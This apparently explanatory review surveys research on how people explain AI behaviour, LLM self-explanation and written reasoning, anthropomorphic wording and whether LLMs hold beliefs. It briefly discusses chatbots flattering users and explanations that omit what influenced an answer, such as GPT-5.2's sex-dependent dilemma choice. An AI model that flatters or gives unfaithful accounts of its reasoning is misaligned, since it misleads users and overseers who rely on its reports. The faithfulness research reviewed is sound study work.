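| "It wanted to be encouraging" | The chatbot will probably praise the user's poem too | When it will criticise instead |
| "Raters rewarded flattery" | Other models with similar training will probably flatter people, and stricter raters might reduce this | What it will say about a particular plan |
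| "These features were active" | Suppressing the features should make the reply less flattering | Which other requests will activate them |

The first explanation applies the intentional stance after the event, so anyone can give it without technical knowledge, but it is also easy to invent. If the chatbot had called the plan poor, the friend could have said that it wanted to be honest. An explanation that could fit either reply doesn't help much in predicting the next one. The training explanation has a similar weakness, since raters reward accuracy as well as flattery. The mechanistic explanation is more exact, but researchers can interpret only parts of what happens inside an LLM, and users normally can't see any of it.

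### How people explain what robots do

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain one another's behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour by causes, such as a loose rug that made someone trip. They usually explain intentional behaviour by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. They can also mention the history behind those reasons, or whatever enabled the person to succeed.

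The training explanation resembles a history of reasons. "Her parents taught her to be kind" explains why a person likes to encourage others, but not what she was thinking when she praised the plan. The mechanistic explanation has no obvious place in Malle's scheme for intentional behaviour, because people rarely explain a friend's compliment by the activity of her neurons.

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) tested whether people explain a robot's behaviour in the same way as a human's. They showed students pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person (47 students) or a humanoid robot (43 students). The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation, including goals, temporary states, lasting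 dispositions and uncontrollable events.

The two groups gave very similar ratings, though they differed systematically in how plausible they found goals and dispositions. Students also agreed with one another about the robot nearly as much as about the person. However, all seven types of explanation came from a model of how people explain human behaviour. A student who thought the robot was just running a program had no option that clearly expressed this, so the study can't show that people prefer reasons to mechanisms.

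Thellman and de Graaf cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle as further evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour with the concepts they use for humans. They therefore recommend that robots explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires. They argue that people don't want an account of everything a machine computed, and that someone who asks why a robot did one thing often wants to know why it didn't do something else.

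People's explanations can credit a robot with mental abilities it may not have. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person moved a ball from under one cup to another while a robot called Pepper was looking away. Nineteen per cent attributed Pepper's behaviour to its belief that the person was deceiving it. The researchers doubt that such robots form beliefs about people's minds. Participants who gave this explanation were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation, so how people explain a machine's behaviour may affect how they treat it.

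There is less evidence about software without a body. Waytz and colleagues found that students whose computers malfunctioned more were more likely to say their computer had a mind of its own, but the researchers didn't ask them to choose between that and a technical explanation. People might use reasons to explain a chatbot's behaviour more readily than a desktop computer's, because a chatbot can give reasons for its behaviour when asked.

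### Feeling that one understands a human decision

In 2013 an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because an algorithm rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was secret, so nobody could see how it had rated him. Judges also assess defendants without explaining how they do it. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that people find this less troubling partly because they wrongly think they understand how a judge decides.

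Three experiments had about 400 participants each. Participants read that either a human or an algorithm assessed a defendant, a job applicant's video interview or a medical scan. They rated how well they understood the assessment process, from 1 to 7. Half gave the rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, marking anything they couldn't explain as a "gap".

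| Decision | Human: rated first | Human: explained first | Algorithm: rated first | Algorithm: explained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for both, but much more for the human. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to describe it.

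The researchers attribute part of the difference to projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way. To test this, the researchers told some participants that judging a defendant's risk is easy and others that it is hard. Those told it was easy felt they understood their own judgement better and had a larger illusion of understanding the judge. Their illusion of understanding the algorithm did not differ significantly. In another experiment, asking people to think about how they differed from a radiologist reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist.

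These ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision-maker, which may differ from how well they can predict it. A person who can't describe how a recruiter thinks might still predict the recruiter's choices fairly well, just as most people can predict how a friend will react without knowing any psychology. Bonezzi and colleagues also gave participants no information about how either decision-maker worked, and their algorithms didn't communicate in words. If the illusion comes from projection, a chatbot that explains itself in ordinary sentences could produce a stronger illusion than a risk score alone. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but experiments on chatbots' explanations have measured both how confident people feel and how well they predict.

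### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a way to test whether an LLM's explanation of its answer gives people the right idea of how it will answer other questions. They call the property "counterfactual simulatability". "Counterfactual" refers to changed versions of the original question, and "simulate" here means predicting the model's answer. The test has five steps:

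1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Asked whether eagles can fly, for example, it says yes, because all birds can fly.
2. Someone writes a related question to which the explanation implies an answer, such as whether penguins can fly.
3. A person who has seen the first answer and the explanation predicts how the model will answer the related question. Here they should predict "yes", even though they know that penguins can't fly.
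4. The model answers the related question.
5. The researchers compare the answer with the prediction and repeat the process for many questions.

An explanation's precision is the share of predictions based on it that are correct. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find there. The explanation sounded sensible but was a misleading guide to GPT-4's other answer. In general, explanations that people found more plausible weren't more precise.

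Precision alone doesn't reveal how much the explanation helped, since people might have predicted the answer without it. Later studies therefore measure the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted whether GPT-4 would say yes or no to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

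The effect depended somewhat on how the researchers had changed the question:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by one of three LLMs | 46–58% | 47–58% |

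When the follow-up reversed an assumption, participants predicted GPT-4's answers less accurately than chance, and the explanations barely helped. Participants often noticed that a condition had changed, but the explanation didn't mention that condition. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. Explanations could also mislead. One participant wrongly took an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs as a clue to what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

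The sample is too small to establish a gain of two percentage points. Each row of the table is based on 100 questions (or 100 for each LLM), so the largest improvement is six questions. Overall, the gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance. Predictions by the same person, or about the same original question, are also likely to be similar, so the 700 provide less information than 700 independent predictions would. The volunteers were university students interested in AI, and most used LLMs frequently.

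The rise in confidence is much larger, but participants always saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may have contributed. Their confidence ratings also measured whether they felt able to reason about GPT-4's answer, not how likely they thought their prediction was to be right, so a rating of 4.38 can't be converted into an expected accuracy and compared with 63 per cent. Even so, Schuff and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much simpler program.

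### Why LLMs seem to gain more from explanations than people do

Because human participants are expensive, most researchers now have other LLMs make the predictions. Explanations usually help these LLMs much more than they help people. In the January study by Hong and Roth, the average gain was about 15 percentage points for a stronger LLM and about 31 for a weaker one.

Much of this difference comes from the rules of the task. People had to guess every time, but the LLMs could decline to guess, which counted as a mistake. In one typical comparison, the weaker LLM attempted 57 per cent of the questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them, so its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent, so the explanations helped mainly by leading it to attempt more questions. On the questions that people also answered,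 an LLM made the same prediction as the human only about 60 per cent of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a human participant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide stronger evidence that explanations carry some useful information. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real records. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, explained its judgement, and then judged a second patient who differed in one or two respects. Five other LLMs predicted the second judgement with and without seeing the explanation.

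Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A predictor that is already right 90 per cent of the time can't gain more than 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The same formula gives about 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's human participants, but the comparison is rough because the questions and models were so different. It is still unknown whether people could use the explanations in Mayne's study as well as the LLMs did.

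### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many LLMs write out reasoning before they answer, and there is a good argument for treating it as evidence of how they reach their answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they gave predictors this reasoning or the explanations meant for users.

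Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a later paper, compares the two kinds of text using three small models that answered questions about encyclopaedia passages. Reasoning written before an answer raised another LLM's success at predicting the next answer by 18 to 24 points. Justifications written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points. (The January study found no such advantage, so it probably depends on the task.)

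But most of this help seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Predictions still improved a lot when the predictor saw one model's reasoning and had to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning, for example, improved predictions by 24 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two models. If the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention some institution, that helps to predict any competent model's answers.

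To isolate what is specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanation with one written by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for prediction in all five model families, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points of normalised gain.

They interpret this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that LLMs have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and produce an explanation in the same way as any other text. These positions may be easier to reconcile than they sound. If the same weights produce both a judgement and its explanation, both may reflect the same tendencies, such as relying heavily on a patient's age. The explanation would then be informative even if the model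 had not observed its own workings.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking the reasoning for any mention of the cue. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper, used this method. Mayne and colleagues object that such tests are becoming less useful because the cues have less influence on newer models.

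Mayne and colleagues' own method still finds explanations that leave out factors affecting the model's answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women. The pedestrians' sex seems to have influenced its choice, although the explanation didn't mention it. Across the models with reported figures, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Some of these failures may reflect chance in the models' answers, but repeated runs of two models suggested that chance wasn't the main cause of unreliable explanations.

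It is difficult to establish what influenced a model's answer, and therefore what an explanation omitted. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many tests delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes, but an LLM may give a different answer because of a missing comma, or the same answer after every relevant word has been deleted. They suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a doctor can check whether the evidence a model cites supports a diagnosis without knowing whether that evidence produced the model's answer. This doesn't help a user predict the model's answer for the next patient, and they accept that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

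The distinction between justifying an answer and explaining its origin also underlies an objection to calling the written text "thinking". The word suggests that readers are seeing the process that produced the answer, but the text shows none of the very large amount of arithmetic the model carries out for every token. The earlier experiment on reasoning texts also showed that readers often misjudge how the visible parts are connected. The text is still part of the process if the model uses it to compute the answer. The term "written reasoning" describes what users can see without implying that it is complete.

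### People's explanations of themselves

Like LLMs, people can explain their choices fluently but leave out some of the influences on them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None of the shoppers volunteered its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with whatever causes seem plausible, much as an outside observer would.

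People usually remember what they have said, so someone who refuses on principle to steer a car into four women may feel bound by that principle a minute later, when the victims would be men. In Mayne's study, by contrast, a model answered each case separately, so it had no earlier statement to be consistent with. A chatbot that still has its explanation in its context window might behave more consistently.

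Listeners may also give a person's explanation too much credit because they can imagine having the same reasons. None of these studies of LLM explanations gave human explainers the same test, including the follow-up questions, so they don't show whether people explain themselves better than LLMs do.

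## How AI is described, and what the wording does to readers

"The model struggled with the question" and "the model's answer was wrong" may describe the same chatbot error, but the first suggests that somebody was trying. Critics worry that such human-like wording makes readers overestimate AI systems. This is a serious problem only if the wording is common and changes what readers believe or do. There is much better evidence that it is common than that it affects readers.

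### Guessing the missing pronoun

A pronoun test like the one for people's metaphors about AI also works on longer texts. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, use it to measure how far a text presents a system as human. They adapted a method for detecting dehumanising language, which does the reverse. The measure has four steps:

1. A program finds every sentence that mentions the system.
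2. It replaces the system's name with a blank.
3. RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, gives the probability of each pronoun in the blank.
4. The program scores each sentence by the logarithm of the ratio between the human and non-human probabilities, as in the metaphor study, and averages the scores over all the sentences.

A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human ones are about 2.7 times as likely. Here are two sentences with made-up probabilities:

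| Sentence | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) struggles with long documents | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| (blank) contains twelve layers | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 |

A text with only these two sentences would have an average score of −1.15, so a text can score well below zero and still contain human-like wording.

To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked the anthropomorphic ones. The sentences they marked were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. Sentences about people also scored much higher than sentences about software.

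The score doesn't depend on whether the writer believes the system is like a person. One high-scoring example, a warning against anthropomorphism, begins "Large language models don't actually think". A low-scoring example is about a company making AI models that can mimic human cognition. The models are the subject of "think" in the first example and something a company builds in the second. Cheng and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because RoBERTa was trained on English text already full of metaphors that describe things as if they were human.

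### The rise in research papers

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, hiding words such as "model", "system" and "algorithm". The average score rose over the period, as it did in the ACL Anthology, a separate collection of computational linguistics papers. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

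Most of this writing is still far from treating software as a person. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Part of the overall rise comes from the growing number of machine-learning papers, since machine learning was the only one of the ten largest fields whose writing became more anthropomorphic over time. "Learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and in machine learning it is the ordinary technical term for adjusting a model's weights during training.

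Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, updated the results with a simpler measure, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above zero:

| Papers | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |
| Computer science, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Computer science papers that mention LLMs, same period | Over 40% | 48% |

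The percentages probably depend on how the researchers assembled each collection. The gap between 11 per cent in 2022 and 34 per cent in January 2023 can't be a sudden change in how researchers write, especially since the earlier study had found computational linguistics more anthropomorphic than most fields. The rise within each row is therefore more informative. An abstract counts if it contains just one anthropomorphic sentence, so "48 per cent" sounds more dramatic than it is.

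Hand counts give different figures again. Shardlow and Przybyła (2023), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, looked at the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 meeting of the main conference on computational linguistics. Of these, 81 concerned language models, and 32 of those 81 (40 per cent) used anthropomorphic terms. They counted mild phrases, such as a model that "solves" a problem or "uses" a technique, reasoning that the researchers do the solving and choose the technique. Many such phrases probably wouldn't make "he" a likelier pronoun for the model than "it".

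One of the two made these judgements alone, and they say they weren't aiming for a precise count. Their guide to wording shows how hard it is to draw the line. They call "the model learnt the data structure" ambiguous and "we taught the model how to understand" explicitly anthropomorphic, which seems reasonable. But they also call "the model correctly identified the labels" explicitly anthropomorphic, though many readers would see it as a plain technical report.

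Ibrahim and Cheng argue that thinking of models in human terms can limit research as well as mislead the public. For example, researchers often have a model reason by writing out steps in words, as a person might, although it can instead pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This shows that alternatives exist, but not that describing models in human terms caused anyone to overlook them. Ibrahim and Cheng also accept that human comparisons have been productive and have inspired methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

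### What chatbots write about themselves

A chatbot's own replies can suggest a human speaker, however journalists and researchers describe it. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 replies for *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. The replies came from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts. The researchers added sources until they stopped finding new kinds of expression that suggest a human speaker, and identified 19 kinds in total.

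One kind of reply expresses vulnerability, which suggests that the system could be hurt. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me." Another kind covers identity and comparisons with people. Some replies imply a human life without mentioning feelings, as when Meta's chatbot described an air conditioner "that I never ended up using". Even a denial can sound human, such as "Haha, I'm just an AI", also from Meta's chatbot.

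DeVrio and colleagues chose replies that somebody had already described as human-like or harmful, so their collection can't show how common such expressions are. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) tries to measure this by applying a version of AnthroScore to a model's output, with the word "I" hidden. But this changes what the score measures, from whether a text describes something as human to whether it reads as if a human wrote it. Sentences without "I" also need an artificial opening, which lowers their scores.

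### Videos about machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of LLMs change what people think of them. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and shared an introduction, a conclusion and an account of how LLMs learn from data.

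The rest of each video followed one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how LLMs produce text (the physical stance), and the tool video covered the tasks that LLMs are good for (the design stance). The companion video presented LLMs as possible social partners with intentions (the intentional stance). Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

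| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised people's ratings of LLMs' cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point, but it didn't persuade the average viewer that LLMs have much of an emotional life. Participants may partly have been repeating what they had just heard. Repetition can't fully explain the difference, though, because the difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned.

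The companion video did not make people trust LLMs more. Average trust in LLMs' output was 4.77 out of 7 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. In the geography quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general. Given the video result, that correlation may reflect other differences between people, and believing that ChatGPT is conscious may have little or no effect on trust.

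In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were right. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that people can scuba-dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is completely banned.

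People in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74 and 77 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between groups. But the machine video made people warier of contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57 per cent of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62 per cent for all participants.

This extra caution was of limited use in the experiment, because Theta's self-contradictory replies were right as often as its other replies. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong. The videos also taught people different things, so it is unclear whether the machine video's effect came from its vocabulary or from its explanation of how LLMs produce text.

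### Product descriptions

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of the same product. It cites Emily Tucker, a director at Georgetown Law, who announced in 2022 that she would stop using the term "artificial intelligence" because it could lead the public to overestimate what the technology can do. If she is right, people should trust the product more when the description is human-like.

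The researchers invented 16 products, such as tutoring apps and self-driving vehicles, and wrote two short descriptions of each, one human-like and one plain. Each human-like description either presented the product as a thinker, as an agent, or as something that talks with its users, or described it in biological terms such as "neurons". In two studies with 954 participants in total, people chose between two products of the same type, one with each kind of description.

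When people were asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a split of 51 to 49 per cent. The split was the same when they were asked which product would give its users better output. Neither result differs significantly from an even split, and with almost 5,000 choices on each question, the researchers would very probably have detected an average preference of, say, 55 per cent.

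Some products seemed to benefit from human-like wording. In the first study, descriptions that presented recommender systems and personal assistants as thinkers did better than plain descriptions. In the second, the researchers described personal assistants as agents instead, and these descriptions also did better than plain ones. When they used the "thinker" wording for tutoring and shopping apps, it gave no advantage. The type of product therefore seems to matter more than the type of human-like wording.

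Participants' comments suggest that many were thinking about the products themselves. One preferred a system that recommended hobbies over one that dealt with money because less could go wrong. This makes the experiment a demanding test of wording, because the wording had to outweigh real differences between two products. The experiment also can't show how much people trusted either product, because someone who distrusted both still had to choose one.

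### "I", "the system" and a voice

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans prewritten answers from a pretend LLM to questions about cooking, travel, careers, health disorders and medicines. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half of the participants only read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Using "I" instead of "the system" made the answers seem more accurate and less risky in only one context.

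*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 1,485 of these participants, in four generational groups of similar size. The pronoun made no difference to how human-like people found the system. The voice raised those ratings by about half a point on a scale that goes up to 25, and made the answers seem slightly more accurate. But people who heard the voice were more likely to mention a robotic style when explaining whether the system was like a real person.

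Generation mattered more than either cue. Gen Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the system about 1.1 points less human-like than the average of the four generations, and also less trustworthy and less accurate. The voice had a similar effect in every generation. An earlier abstract, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the sample as 1,530. It reports that Baby Boomers were more likely to check answers about medicines and health disorders against other sources, while Gen Z was more likely to check answers about cooking, so the youngest adults were not more careful about everything.

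The experiment suggests that removing the word "I" from a chatbot's factual answers would do little to reduce overtrust. However, the change of pronoun affected only the opening words of otherwise identical answers. A chatbot that begs its user not to hate it might well have a larger effect.

### Brief exposure and years of use

These results weaken the claim that human-like vocabulary makes people trust AI too much. The companion video changed what people said about LLMs' minds but didn't make them rely on Theta more, and human-like product descriptions barely increased trust. Experiments on human-like chatbot design have also found little overall effect on trust. Human-like vocabulary may still cause other harms that these experiments didn't measure, such as confusion over who is responsible when a system fails.

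Even the effect on beliefs about minds may fade quickly. In the second video experiment, some people rated LLMs' mental capacities before working with Theta's answers and others after. Among those who had seen the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.83 in the group that rated before the task and 5.41 in the group that rated after it. This comparison was exploratory and only just significant, and Theta made far more mistakes than a typical chatbot would. Still, a few minutes with a faulty system may undo much of the effect of a five-minute video.

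However, people see far more than one video or product description. They read for years that AI "learns", "thinks" and "understands", and these words can become so familiar that nobody notices they are metaphors. An experiment can't undo that exposure, even in its comparison group. People who read Inie and colleagues' plain descriptions had presumably seen thousands elsewhere that made AI sound human, so the study shows that changing the words in one more description makes little difference. We can't infer from it what people would believe if the usual vocabulary had always been different.

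Changes over time also don't show whether human-like wording has a strong cumulative effect. If it does, people should rate LLMs' capacities higher as the wording spreads. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of cognitive capacities in the video experiments fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. But Chen and colleagues screened the first group by how much they knew about AI and the second by how often they used LLMs, so the groups may have differed from the start. The second group had also had nine more months to see chatbots make mistakes, which could have lowered the ratings even if the wording was raising them.

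## Whether to say that an AI system knows, believes or wants

Human-like wording can be wrong even if it has little effect on how much readers trust a system. Someone who writes that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru is making a claim about the chatbot that needs support. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would support it. Some want evidence that the system can check what is true and change its answers accordingly. Others think it is enough if people can reliably predict what the system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

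### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers' habit of giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, most of all himself (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). The programmer chooses the name, and it doesn't affect how the program runs, so it isn't evidence that the program understands anything.

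McDermott's remedy was to give the part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see whether anyone still thinks the part understands. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, repeats his example of a program that stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind". If "state of mind" becomes G1073, the program has only a link between the word "happiness" and G1073, which looks much less like knowledge.

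This is a good argument against trusting names. It has less force against people who say an LLM knows things, because most of them have never seen its code and judge it by its answers. It applies better to terms developers chose, such as "thinking" for the text a model writes before it answers.

Freire and colleagues raise a similar worry about grammar. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", ChatGPT is the subject of "says", where readers usually expect a speaker, so they may attribute a speaker's intentions to it too. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. But everyone agrees that clouds have no faces, while people disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs. Anyone who calls a particular case pareidolia therefore needs separate evidence that the belief is missing, or they are assuming an answer just as the reader did.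 Freire and colleagues partly allow for this by defining the term as a possible mismatch between a strong impression and weak evidence, and by accepting that some attributions may be correct.

### Predicting words and knowing facts

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a reason for thinking that the belief is missing. His argument concerns the "bare" model, meaning the network and its weights without the product around it:

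1. A bare model only estimates which words are likely to follow a piece of text.
2. Believing something, in the full sense, requires an ability to tell true from false, which people exercise by looking, asking others and changing their minds.
3. Estimating likely words doesn't give a model that ability.
4. A bare model therefore has no beliefs, and neither does a simple chatbot that only adds turn-taking.

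A language model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". It does the same thing both times, although only the first continuation states a fact. Shanahan points out that knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle twinkle" can't be the same as knowing a fact, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one. In the same way, a model could have learned that "Burundi" is a likely next word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

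He accepts everyday uses of these words. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this is harmless because they don't go on to treat the phone as a person. He also accepts saying that a model "stores" or "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does.

The first premise correctly describes a bare model's output, but not how the model arrives at its estimates. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues with a small model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the moves it predicted changed. So a system can come to track a state of affairs because doing so helps it predict. This isn't yet belief by Shanahan's standard, because the model couldn't check its internal board against a real one.

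The second premise may seem too strict. A prisoner in solitary confinement can't look anything up but still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner would change her mind if a map showed otherwise, and that this readiness is what matters for belief.

Shanahan's conclusion about chatbots is more dated than his conclusion about bare models. The chatbot he described in 2022 only answered questions. Many current systems search the web, and a programming agent can run its code, see a test fail and revise the code. The results enter the context window and affect what the model writes next. Shanahan anticipated systems that consult outside sources and thought the case for saying they have beliefs was stronger, though he still warned that they are very different from people who share a world. His argument therefore doesn't give the same answer for every product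 that contains an LLM.

### Belief as reliable prediction

Taking the intentional stance can be a purely practical choice, but in *True Believers* Dennett went further and argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably and richly predictable from that stance. His criterion doesn't require a system to check facts in any particular way. Philosophers call views like Dennett's interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) states the view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples.

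The argument for using mental verbs has two premises. The first is interpretationism, which many philosophers deny. The second is that we can predict what LLMs do by attributing beliefs to them, which experiments can test.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the second premise on nine LLMs. The models had to judge whether patients should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average. Each task had 500 cases. For every case, the models were given three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

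Most of the decisions came in groups that looked different but called for the same choice. For a kidney patient, three equivalent instructions would be:

- Recommend a test if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent.
- Treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary test.
- Take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

If p is the chance of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p − (1 − p) is more than zero, or p is above 0.2. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1).

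Smolin and Wilder then gave each case a number z between 0 and 1, representing how strongly the model believed that the patient was ill or the player was the werewolf. They assumed that z affects a yes-or-no decision through the formula

log [ P(yes) / (1 − P(yes)) ] = α + β × log [ z / (1 − z) ]

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β belong to the question, while z belongs to the case. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. This could work only if a model's answers about a case had something in common that a single number could capture.

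For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding a second number for each case brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked provided over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power that came from using all the other answers. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the relation between belief and decision to two of the three kinds of problem, it still predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third.

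Less capable models were much harder to predict. Some also acted only at a higher probability when the researchers described the same choice as a bet. People are inconsistent in similar ways, so Smolin and Wilder don't treat every inconsistency as proof that a model lacks a belief.

The result survives McDermott's renaming, because z predicts the answers equally well if it is called G0034. Whether it deserves the name "belief" depends on how it behaves when conditions change:

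| What an observer changes | Counts for belief | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a probability, then a decision, then a bet | One degree of confidence fits all the answers | The answers contradict one another without a pattern |
| Adds relevant evidence | All related answers shift in the appropriate direction | Only the answer to the question just asked shifts |
| Changes an irrelevant detail of wording | The answers stay much the same | The answers flip |

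Smolin and Wilder mainly tested whether the models' answers agreed with each other, with some changes of wording. They didn't systematically add new evidence, so their results are less informative about whether the models revise beliefs as they should.

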